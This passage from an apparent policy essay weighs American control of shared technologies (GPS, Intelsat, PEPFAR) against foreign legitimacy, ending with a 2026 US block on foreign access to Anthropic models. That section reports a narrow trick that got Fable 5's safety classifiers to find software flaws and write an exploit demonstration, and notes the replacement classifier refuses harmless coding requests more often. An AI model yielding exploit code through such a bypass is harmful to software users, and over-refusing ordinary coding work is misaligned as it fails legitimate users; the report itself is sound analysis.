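About 160 of the UN's 193 members have no stake in any satellite navigation system. The United States, Russia, China and Europe have global systems, and India and Japan have regional ones. Some of the countries without a stake may trust Washington, but many could never have afforded an alternative, so their inaction is weak evidence of consent. They are also less vulnerable to losing GPS than they were in 1999, because ordinary phones can now use all four global systems, which gives these countries most of the protection Europe gained by building its own.

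Britain could have afforded its own satellite navigation system. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU excluded it from work on Galileo's secure signal, which Britain had helped pay for. The British government studied a national replacement, dropped the plan in 2020 and continued to rely on GPS. The exclusion is a reason to doubt that coalition membership gives permanent protection, but Britain's decision also suggests that a government can dislike dependence and still find independence too expensive.

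### How Intelsat's votes worked

The United States could have built a satellite telephone network without partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the country had a large technical lead, and that investors were eager to buy shares in Comsat, the private company that Congress set up in 1962 to create a global system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. The US government still wanted partners because a shared network would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in poorer countries. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory. The likely alternative to a shared network was a system run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mostly have served rich countries.

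The 1964 treaty, whose text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), listed nineteen founding members. Each member's share of the votes equaled its share of the costs, which the members estimated at $200 million. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. New members could take no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 83 percent of 61, or 50.6 percent. Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1 percent, but that share could have fallen to 49.9 percent, too low for the guaranteed majority that Forethought describes.

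The members tried to agree unanimously. If they couldn't, the Americans could settle ordinary questions alone, but they needed 12.5 more votes for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellite. The other founders had 39 votes, so they could block a proposal if members with more than 26.5 refused. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6 together, but all the Europeans had 30.5. After a sixty-day deadlock, the Americans needed only 8.5 more votes for the main decisions about building the first global network. Britain's 8.4 was just short of that, but Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Americans could then get their way without any European support.

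The Europeans had several complaints. Comsat managed the system on everyone's behalf while also representing its largest owner. American firms won most of the contracts, although the treaty called for spreading work among members when bids were equally good. The Americans also opposed separate regional networks, and Europe had no rocket that could launch a communications satellite. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, Washington agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. The satellite went up in 1974, and the episode strengthened the case for Ariane, the European rocket that first flew in 1979.

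The 1964 treaty required members to negotiate permanent terms later, which the Europeans wanted because they expected the American lead to shrink. The resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973. An international staff gradually replaced Comsat as manager. Every country had one vote in an assembly, which mostly made recommendations. A board of twenty or more governors ran the business. Their votes were based on each member's use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors.

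| Rules | American votes | What the Americans needed for a major decision | What could pass against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 treaty | 61% at first | 12.5 more points | Nothing |
| 1964 treaty, after sixty days' deadlock on the first global network | 61% at first | 8.5 more points | Nothing |
| Permanent agreement, from 1973 | 40% at most | 26.7 more points if they had 40, and at least three other governors | Anything that all but three governors supported |

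Under the permanent agreement, the Americans could no longer win a vote alone. They could still block many decisions, but if no more than two other governors sided with them, the rest of the board could overrule them. The American share kept falling as other countries' traffic grew, to about a quarter in the 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s.

### The price of sharing

Negotiators finished the 1964 treaty two years after the law that created Comsat. They moved quickly partly because the Americans left out the United Nations and developing countries, which they expected to demand one vote per country. Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, but Comsat had ordered it before the treaty existed, so the launch date is little evidence of how fast partners can work. The members aimed for global coverage by late 1967 and achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Launch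 failures contributed to the delay, and an all-American project would probably have used the same rockets.

The permanent terms took much longer. Members had hoped to bring them into force by January 1970, but they took effect three years late, after three international conferences and a series of working meetings. Defenders of premise 4 predict this sort of delay. However, the interim rules stayed in force throughout, so Intelsat kept launching satellites during the negotiations.

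In return, the United States got most of what it wanted. Other founders agreed to pay 39 percent of the initial estimate, or $78 million. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Ghana, India and Indonesia among the parties, and more than 140 countries had joined by 2001. Forethought notes that Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, while the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. The Americans also had the most votes in the decision that mattered most to them, the choice of satellite type. They got the satellites they wanted, which stay above one point on the equator in high orbits. They preferred this type because it needed simpler ground stations and suited poorer countries better.

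Poorer members benefited from a rule that everyone must pay the same rate for the same service. When competition pushed down prices in rich countries, Intelsat had to lower them in poor countries too. A Ghanaian telephone company could rely on this rule without asking for a favour. An AGI project could adopt a similar rule for access to its models.

Intelsat gave its members votes, but the richest ones still lost interest. Europe built its own satellite network, and the United States permitted competitors from 1984. After the Cold War, Washington had less reason to court poor countries through satellites, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the new company kept serving countries that depended on it. The United States has supported GPS for longer, although foreigners have no votes in it, because the American armed forces and economy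 need it. In both systems American generosity followed American need, which counts against premise 3.

### Whether foreign votes were worth it

Judging by Intelsat, premise 4 is wrong as a general claim. Participation slowed the permanent agreement and reduced American influence, but it brought money, ground stations and members to a network that was useless unless other countries connected to it. The Americans thought this was worth giving up votes for before anyone forced the exchange on them.

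The premise is more convincing for GPS, because its satellites also guide American weapons. In March 2003, as American troops invaded Iraq, the US government confirmed that it could deny GPS to enemies in a war zone. France and Germany opposed the invasion, and if they had shared control of GPS, they might have had a say in whether to do so. Many foreigners would see that as the main advantage of shared control, though an American general would see it as a serious drawback. Premise 4 therefore depends on whose drawbacks we count, and a defense of legitimacy abroad can't count only American ones.

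The Commission had wanted a joint system, and Europe spent billions on duplicating GPS after the Americans refused to share control. The duplication did little harm and gave everyone a backup, but a second AGI project could start a race in which both sides neglected safety. On the other hand, Galileo was a project of many governments, and it started eight years late and cost several times the original estimate. A coalition to build AGI would probably have similar problems unless one member could settle most questions, as the Americans could in Intelsat's early years.

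Under MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", members might not settle the permanent terms until after AGI exists, when the American lead could be growing. Intelsat's members settled theirs while the American lead in satellites was shrinking, so we can't tell from its history how such talks would go.

Civilian and military uses would also be harder to separate in an AGI project. Intelsat's permanent agreement barred it from providing specialised services for military purposes, and armed forces built their own networks, so governments could share the civilian system without exposing their most sensitive secrets. An AGI model that schedules hospital staff might also be able to plan a cyberattack, so partners could not easily share one use without the other.

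GPS and Intelsat differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of votes. GPS is a free broadcast that began as a weapon system, while Intelsat sold telephone lines. Both worked, so they can't show how often national or shared projects fail. Neither gave its owner the power to disarm other countries, which is the main worry about AGI. They also reveal little about what foreigners thought of American authority, since a government could join Intelsat for the telephone lines, and a driver in Jakarta may use GPS without knowing who runs it.

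## AIDS relief and survey experiments: whether results win approval

An American AIDS programme is a better test than GPS of whether benefits win approval, because pollsters asked people in the recipient countries about the United States while the money was arriving. It also became a test of premise 3 in 2025, when a new US administration cut it back. Polls are evidence only of sociological legitimacy. Researchers have also run experiments that separate the effect of good results from the effect of having a say in decisions.

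### Treatment for twenty million people

President George W. Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in January 2003. By then, drugs had made HIV survivable in rich countries, but very few Africans could get them. PEPFAR paid for drugs, tests, prevention and health workers in more than 50 countries. *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), a fact sheet from the American health-policy organisation KFF, reports that Congress has provided over $130 billion, including contributions to the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2024 PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people, about two-thirds of all those receiving it worldwide.

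PEPFAR reports that it has saved 26 million lives. This figure comes from comparing the real epidemic with a modelled one in which the programme never existed, so it depends on assumptions such as how many drugs African governments would have bought themselves once prices fell. The Stanford physician Eran Bendavid and his colleagues instead compared nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with 18 others. In 2012 they estimated that it had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008, assuming that deaths in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Their estimate is far below 26 million partly because it covers so few countries and years.

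If PEPFAR saved 26 million lives, each cost about $5,000. If it saved half that many, each cost about $10,000, which is still very cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services. The $6 billion that Congress provided for 2026 is about 0.02 percent of American output, whereas the Marshall Plan averaged more than 1 percent. PEPFAR is probably the best evidence for premise 2. It also gives premise 3 some support, because the United States kept it going for 22 years without needing much from most of the recipients.

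The recipients did not control the programme. Until 2025, 25 countries had to prepare yearly plans for approval by an American official, the Global AIDS Coordinator. From 2006 until 2008, Congress required a third of the prevention money to go to programmes that promoted abstinence until marriage. Zambians had no vote on that rule, which reflected an American argument about sex more than any Zambian request. By contrast, recipient countries develop the programmes that the Global Fund finances, and some of their governments sit on its board. The United States is the fund's largest single donor, so the US government has not always believed premise 4.

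### Opinion of the United States

We can't tell from a simple comparison of countries whether PEPFAR improved America's image, because Washington might give more aid to countries that already like it. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) addresses this problem by using the severity of each country's HIV epidemic as an instrument. A worse epidemic brings a country more American AIDS money but presumably gives its people no other reason to like the United States. If people in countries with worse epidemics also think better of the United States, the aid is the likely cause.

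Goldsmith and colleagues measured opinion with the Gallup World Poll, which asked people whether they approved of the "job performance of the leadership of the United States". They used answers from 2007 to 2010 and controlled for the change from Bush to Obama, according to PRI's *Global health aid to fight HIV/AIDS boosts US's image abroad* (2016). Dartmouth (2014), Horiuchi's university, described the improvement in opinion as substantial and put the number of recipient countries at more than 80. Goldsmith and colleagues attribute the effect to aid that was targeted, sustained, effective and visible.

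The assumption about the epidemic is the weak point, because HIV is most common in southern and eastern Africa, and Africans have usually rated American leadership more highly than people elsewhere have, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AIDS. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. Opinion has also changed a great deal while PEPFAR's budget was fairly steady. Gallup's median approval of American leadership across more than a hundred countries rose from 34 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2009, after Obama took office, and fell from 48 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2017, after Trump did. So aid may explain why Ugandans like the United States more than Pakistanis do, but the choice of president seems to matter more for year-to-year changes in either country's opinion.

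Later research mostly supports the view that aid can improve opinion. Tahir Andrabi and Jishnu Das studied northern Pakistan four years after the 2005 earthquake and found that people living closer to the fault line, where foreign relief workers had been most active, trusted foreigners more. Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler reported in 2022 that American aid projects in Africa seemed to increase local support for the United States, while Chinese projects did not increase support for China and may have reduced it. If so, giving aid is not always enough to win recipients' approval.

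An experiment in Bangladesh is less encouraging for the defense. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters told some people in a national survey that the United States had funded a health project, and in 2018 they reported that this slightly improved views of the United States but did not change opinions on foreign policy. Few of those surveyed had recognised the logo that the American aid agency put on its projects, so people had benefited without knowing who paid for them.

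Governments may still respond to public opinion. *Doing well by doing good* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2014), a blog summary of the AIDS study, cites their earlier finding that a good image abroad can bring foreign policy benefits. In the earlier work, the effect depended on whether the issue mattered to the public.

### The cuts of 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump paused almost all foreign aid for 90 days. A limited waiver soon allowed some HIV services to continue, but it covered drugs that prevent infection only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. A programme to protect teenage girls and young women ended. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) describes a temporary stop-work order, the cancellation of many awards and a reorganisation of American health aid. The administration also dissolved the US Agency for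 International Development (USAID), which had run more of PEPFAR than any other agency.

The first forecasts of deaths were very high. UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, warned of about 4 million additional AIDS deaths by 2029 if American support disappeared and nothing replaced it. A paper in *The Lancet* in the summer of 2025 estimated that the loss of all USAID funding, for every disease, would cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, used a simpler method for PEPFAR. It divided the cuts announced by March 2025 by the cost of saving a life and got about 200,000 deaths a year. The calculation assumed that Washington would not restore any money or protect the most urgent services, and that nobody else would step in.

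Later data suggest that the immediate toll was lower than first estimated. Reuters' *US HIV aid provided to 20.6 million as of September* (2026) reports that the State Department counted as many people on treatment as a year earlier, but the count includes 3 million patients whose own governments provided their care. The Center for Global Development thinks deaths were probably "considerably below" its first estimate. It also reports that the number of patients whose tests showed the virus under control fell from 16.0 million to 14.7 million, which could mean that treatment was failing more people or that clinics were testing fewer.

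Deaths in the first year are a poor guide to the total, because someone who missed an HIV test in 2025 may not become ill for years. KFF found large falls in HIV tests, new patients starting treatment and people receiving preventive drugs. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the AIDS research foundation amfAR described "not a collapse but a narrowing" of services, and found that treatment supported by PEPFAR had dropped sharply from its earlier trend in Uganda, Haiti, Zambia, South Africa and Kenya.

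Opinion of the United States fell in the same months, but not necessarily because of the AIDS cuts. In the Democracy Perception Index, a survey of about 100 countries, the net rating of the United States (the percentage of people with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one) fell from +22 in 2024 to −5 in the spring of 2025. Trump had just announced tariffs on most of the world and was arguing with Ukraine, so many people had reasons unrelated to PEPFAR to change their minds. Isolating the effect of aid would require comparing countries that lost a lot of it with similar countries that lost little.

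### Who could stop the cuts

Americans largely decided what happened to PEPFAR. Congress had renewed it four times, usually with support from both parties, but by 2024 it had been caught up in the American dispute over abortion, and lawmakers extended it for only a year. The administration then halted and reorganised it without asking the countries that depended on it. A KFF poll found that less than half of Americans now want their country to play a major role in improving health in poor countries. More Americans thought the changes to aid had done harm than thought they had done good, but people who disapprove of a cut may still not base their vote on it.

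Congress refused the administration's request to cut PEPFAR and provided close to $6 billion for 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*. The State Department told the paper that PEPFAR was now more effective and cost taxpayers less. But *Deadly Slowdown* (2026), by Health GAP, which campaigns for access to HIV treatment, claims that the administration let unspent PEPFAR funds build up to about three times their level at the same point in 2024. Health GAP calls this unlawful. The administration could still spend the money, which remains available for five years.

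A defender can fairly say that American aid was cut back but survived. Most patients kept their treatment, and there are good arguments for asking richer recipients to pay more. The administration's new strategy relies on agreements with individual governments, under which the United States would pay the full current cost of drugs and frontline health workers in 2026 and less after that. These agreements give recipients some say. In December 2025, Kenya's High Court suspended the parts of the country's agreement that would have transferred health data to the United States.

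Still, PEPFAR suggests that premise 3 is fragile. The programme was cheap, effective and popular in both parties for two decades, yet one president could interrupt it within a day. One serious disruption in 22 years is about 4.5 percent a year, close to the invented 4 percent risk used earlier to compare sole and shared control of AGI. A single case can't establish a rate, but a risk of that size no longer looks far-fetched.

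Other governments could partly fill the gap because they could buy drugs elsewhere and spend their own money. Generic manufacturers, mostly in India, sell a year's supply of the standard HIV drugs for around $40 a person. South Africa already paid for most of its own HIV programme, and Nigeria's parliament added $200 million to the 2025 health budget. A second supplier limited the harm, as it did at Tarapur, where France replaced the American fuel. Even so, an interruption can leave people worse off than if the help had come from elsewhere from the start. HIV usually rebounds within weeks when a patient stops taking the drugs, and a clinic that has lost its nurses takes much longer to recover.

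### Experiments on results and a say

Real programmes combine good results with particular ways of making decisions, so we can't tell from public opinion about them which one wins approval. Survey experiments vary the two separately. In a conjoint experiment, a common design, people choose between two imaginary institutions whose features the researchers set at random. If people more often choose institutions with elected leaders, whatever the other features, the elected leaders probably caused the difference.

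Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to choose between commissions that would build an underground railway line. The commissions differed in how much they overspent, how much of their deliberations they published, and whether their members were elected politicians, experts or delegates from local governments. A commission that exceeded its budget by 0 to 10 percent was almost 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that exceeded it by 20 to 30 percent. People also preferred elected members and openness, but these mattered less than results, as defenders of the benevolent hegemon would expect.

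However, good results did not stop people from caring about who sat on the commission. Respondents did not care more about elected members when the overspending was worse, which counts against the argument by American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse that most citizens want a say only when things go wrong. Respondents did care more about who sat on the commission when it could act without the approval of local governments. This finding is awkward for an AGI project without foreign members, because such a project could have far more freedom to act than a railway commission.

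Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested real institutions in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. About 5,700 people rated their confidence in the United Nations, on armed conflict and on climate change, and in the International Monetary Fund, from 0 to 10. Some first read a single favourable sentence, for example that the UN's actions on military conflicts are effective, or that all countries have an equal say in its decisions. Others read nothing. All six kinds of sentence raised confidence, by between 0.26 and 0.53 points:

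| What people read about the institution | Gain in confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It meets in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so most differences between the rows could be chance. Still, the sentence about giving all countries an equal say, which is closest to what premise 4 rejects, had the smallest effect. Perhaps some respondents didn't believe it, since five countries have vetoes in the UN Security Council. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* breaks the results down by subject. All six sentences mattered for the IMF and none for climate change. On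 military conflict, only public meetings and the strengthening of democracy had a clear effect, so telling people that the UN was effective did not noticeably raise their confidence in it. This is weak evidence against the expectation that foreigners will accept an AGI project because it protects them.

The experiment closest to the idea of a hegemon produced a different ranking. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) reports a May 2019 experiment in which 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans saw pairs of invented international organisations and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. Some of these organisations gave a say only to powerful countries, while others gave citizens a say.

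| Change in the organisation | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only the powerful countries | +0.63 | +0.55 |
| Decision-making is public instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| It benefits all countries equally, instead of some more than others | +0.37 | +0.32 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.39 | +0.29 |
| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.18 | −0.22 |

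If we assume that these effects add up, we can roughly compare two organisations. The first is secretive and controlled only by powerful countries, but it solves most problems and benefits everyone equally. The second is open and gives citizens a say, but it performs badly. Among Germans, the first would gain 0.77 points and the second 1.09, about 0.3 more. Among Americans, the second would gain about 0.4 points more than the first. On this evidence, good results can only partly offset a lack of participation.

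That comparison deserves limited weight, because the respondents had nothing at stake. "Solves most important problems" is vague, while an extra 20 percent on the price of a railway is easy to picture, which may be why results mattered more in the experiment by Strebel and colleagues. A working malaria vaccine would be more vivid than either. Germans and Americans also live in rich countries, and may care more about procedure than people who need medicine do. In non-experimental surveys, confidence in the UN has correlated more with people's views of its performance and their general trust in political institutions than with whether they thought it represented them.

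Other experiments test whether people will accept a less democratic process in exchange for results they want. Werner and Snagovsky, in *Do voters support democracy at all costs?*, offered Australians and Britons imaginary leaders who agreed with their views but breached democratic norms. Voters valued both agreement and democracy, but were prepared to give up some democracy. But in experiments about air pollution that crosses European borders, the prospect of good results hardly reduced Germans' and Britons' wish for a fair process. People were also less willing to tolerate bad results when the process was poor. So a government with no foreign participation might win approval abroad while results are good and lose it quickly when they turn bad.

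### Liking a country and accepting its power

These findings should not be added together because the researchers measured different things. Gallup asks about the current leaders of a foreign state, and someone can answer on the basis of one speech. Dellmuth and colleagues chose "confidence" over "approval" because they wanted to measure a general belief that an institution uses its authority properly, beyond satisfaction with its latest decisions. The benevolent-hegemon defense needs more than approval or confidence, since foreigners would also have to put up with American decisions they dislike.

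A woman in Kampala might approve of American leaders because PEPFAR kept her sister alive, and have confidence in the Global Fund too, but still object if the US government decided which AI systems Ugandan schools could use. The Bangladeshi experiment suggests that this combination is common, since people there liked the United States slightly better without agreeing more with its policies.

Afghanistan offers some evidence on whether aid leads people to accept a foreign power on their own territory. Jan Böhnke and Christoph Zürcher surveyed villages in the north-east in 2007 and 2009 and found that aid improved people's view of the Afghan government but not of the foreign forces. People might accept a foreign company's AGI service more easily than foreign soldiers in a war, but the result is a reason to doubt that gratitude for aid leads people to accept those who control it.

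None of these experiments asked about AGI. They asked about institutions much weaker than an AGI project might be, and reading one sentence about the UN on a screen is different from having to depend on it. Dellmuth and colleagues also recruited people online, when just over half of South Africans and fewer than half of Filipinos used the internet, so their samples probably missed many of the poorest people, who would have the most to gain from shared benefits. An experiment on AGI would need to include them. It would also need to offer participants a choice between an effective American system and a slower one in which their own government has a vote, and then ask what they would do if the American system refused them something.

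## The US block on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals for eighteen days from using two models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither was an AGI, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, so the block did far less damage than losing access to an AGI would. But under the benevolent-hegemon defense, foreigners would have to trust the same government that imposed the block, and it did so while American companies still needed Dutch and Taiwanese firms to make their chips.

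### Eighteen days

The dispute grew out of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic did not sell it to the public. In April the company began sharing it with chosen organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers found the same flaws. The first participants were all American, and Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about this. Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also got early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the institute's access to Mythos 5 to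 April, but this must have been Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 was not released until June.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, for everyone. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them.

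Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

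On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved institutions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a small group of American cybersecurity firms, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Semafor broke the story and quoted Lutnick's letter at length, so its count is probably more accurate. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

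Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day and announced that access to both models was restored. However, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had restored Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations" and was still talking to the government about its other partners, at home and abroad.

| Users | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
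|---|---|---|
| Approved US institutions, with their foreign staff | Back on 1 July | Allowed again from 26 June |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Back on 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Everyone else, in the US or abroad | Back on 1 July | Never on general sale |

The legal ban on foreign access lasted eighteen days, but Fable 5's users lost access for nineteen, and foreign organisations waiting for Mythos 5 went without it for longer.

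According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick's earlier letter had also reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

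### The American case

The US government had a serious worry. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If users could bypass Fable's safeguards, anyone with a subscription might have had some of that ability. Amazon researchers found a way to do this, and the government learned of it.

According to the government, Anthropic left it no choice. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut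 down* (2026). A second reason was the White House's suspicion that a partner organisation tied to China had used Mythos, as Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), which cites Reuters.

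Anthropic, by contrast, says the government offered only verbal evidence of one narrow trick, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The trick turned up several vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter, which Bracy quotes. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the ban took tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. By 19 June the letter had more than 170 signatories, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

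The pressure led Anthropic to train a better safeguard, a new classifier that it says blocks the reported trick in over 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says the government's own testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the threat did not warrant so strong a response.

A defender of the American role can argue that a government wanting to keep foreigners dependent and anxious would hardly have restored a commercial product to the whole world in under three weeks. Benno Kass, the Commerce Department's spokesman, made the same point about speed.

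The weakest part of the American case is the choice of remedy. A trick that bypasses Fable's safeguards works as well in the United States as abroad, yet the order on its face let Americans keep using the model. If the worry was Chinese spies, a ban that included Canadians and Norwegians was very broad. The best argument for it is that spies can pose as citizens of other countries, but they can also pose as Americans.

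The legal basis was also uncertain. Officials designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that Anthropic's model weights stay in the United States and foreign customers use them over the internet. Reddie thinks that the law looks broad enough to cover AI but that its application is unsettled. Ten days before the block, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. That scheme was voluntary, and Anthropic had already worked with American and British government testers on Fable's safeguards. Foreign customers therefore had no rule that would have told them when their access might end.

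Foreign governments seem to have had little to do with ending the block, which was lifted through daily talks between Anthropic and American officials. It probably helped that Americans had lost the models too. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and shut the models down for everyone, so American firms had as much reason to complain as European ones. Once Lutnick had a list of American institutions, they got Mythos 5 back first. If the company had been able to check nationality in seconds, it would have been much easier to leave foreigners waiting, and an AGI developer could easily build such a check.

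### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

Several outlets reported that Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and was refused. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, based on The Telegraph's original story, reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House. It quoted a source close to Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* added that officials expected any relaxation to apply to every country at once. DW reported the request and the refusal as fact.

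Every account of Britain's reported request for access to Fable and Mythos rests on unnamed sources, and Starmer's spokesman denied it. His denial, given to Politico, appears in vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary of similar reporting by the New York Post. An American official told the Post that exceptions would make no sense, even for members of the G7. Perhaps British officials sounded out Washington without making a formal request, in which case the leak and the denial could both be accurate. No ally is known to have received an exemption, not even Britain, one of the closest US allies.

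After the block, and days before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that Burnham wouldn't target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Diplomats often give such reassurances, and Britain had trade to protect as well as access to AI. Still, on Pettit's account of domination, we would expect a dependent government to start guessing what the stronger one wants before anyone threatens it.

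### What other leaders said

The leaders of the G7 met in Évian, France, within days of the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access to them. In Brussels, European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the cut-off another wake-up call for Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

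Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former central banker, responded more calmly. He compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008, when too many institutions relied on the same few things. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to learn from it and diversify (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026).

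Some critics overstated the disruption. Al Carns, a British MP and former defence minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off, and The Next Web wrote of hospitals and banks that had built Fable 5 into their work. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so a hospital might have been trying it out but could hardly have come to depend on it, and could go back to an older Anthropic model the same evening. The loss was more serious for security teams who had used Mythos since the spring. Politicians mostly feared the same order coming in five years' time.

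The wish for independence predated the block. The European Commission had proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package to strengthen Europe in chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, and Canada had just published a strategy that promised Canadians a choice of AI tools. Britain had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. Kerry cites a count of 46 countries that had put public money into some 135 such projects. All of this was under way before anyone in Europe could have known about Lutnick's letter, so it is evidence of older doubts about the United States, which the block then seemed to confirm.

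The British Cabinet Office afterwards ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to frontier models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Clemens Fuest, who runs the German economic institute ifo, called for more European data centres, chip factories and power. He put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to match China's current level, and both China and the United States are still building.

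Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and he thinks the June 2026 block is similar. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere. His administration later published much more about its surveillance and added protections for foreigners. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. But Europeans kept using American email and cloud services in enormous numbers. If the block follows the same course, it will do lasting damage to trust but change European habits slowly.

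### The offer on the table

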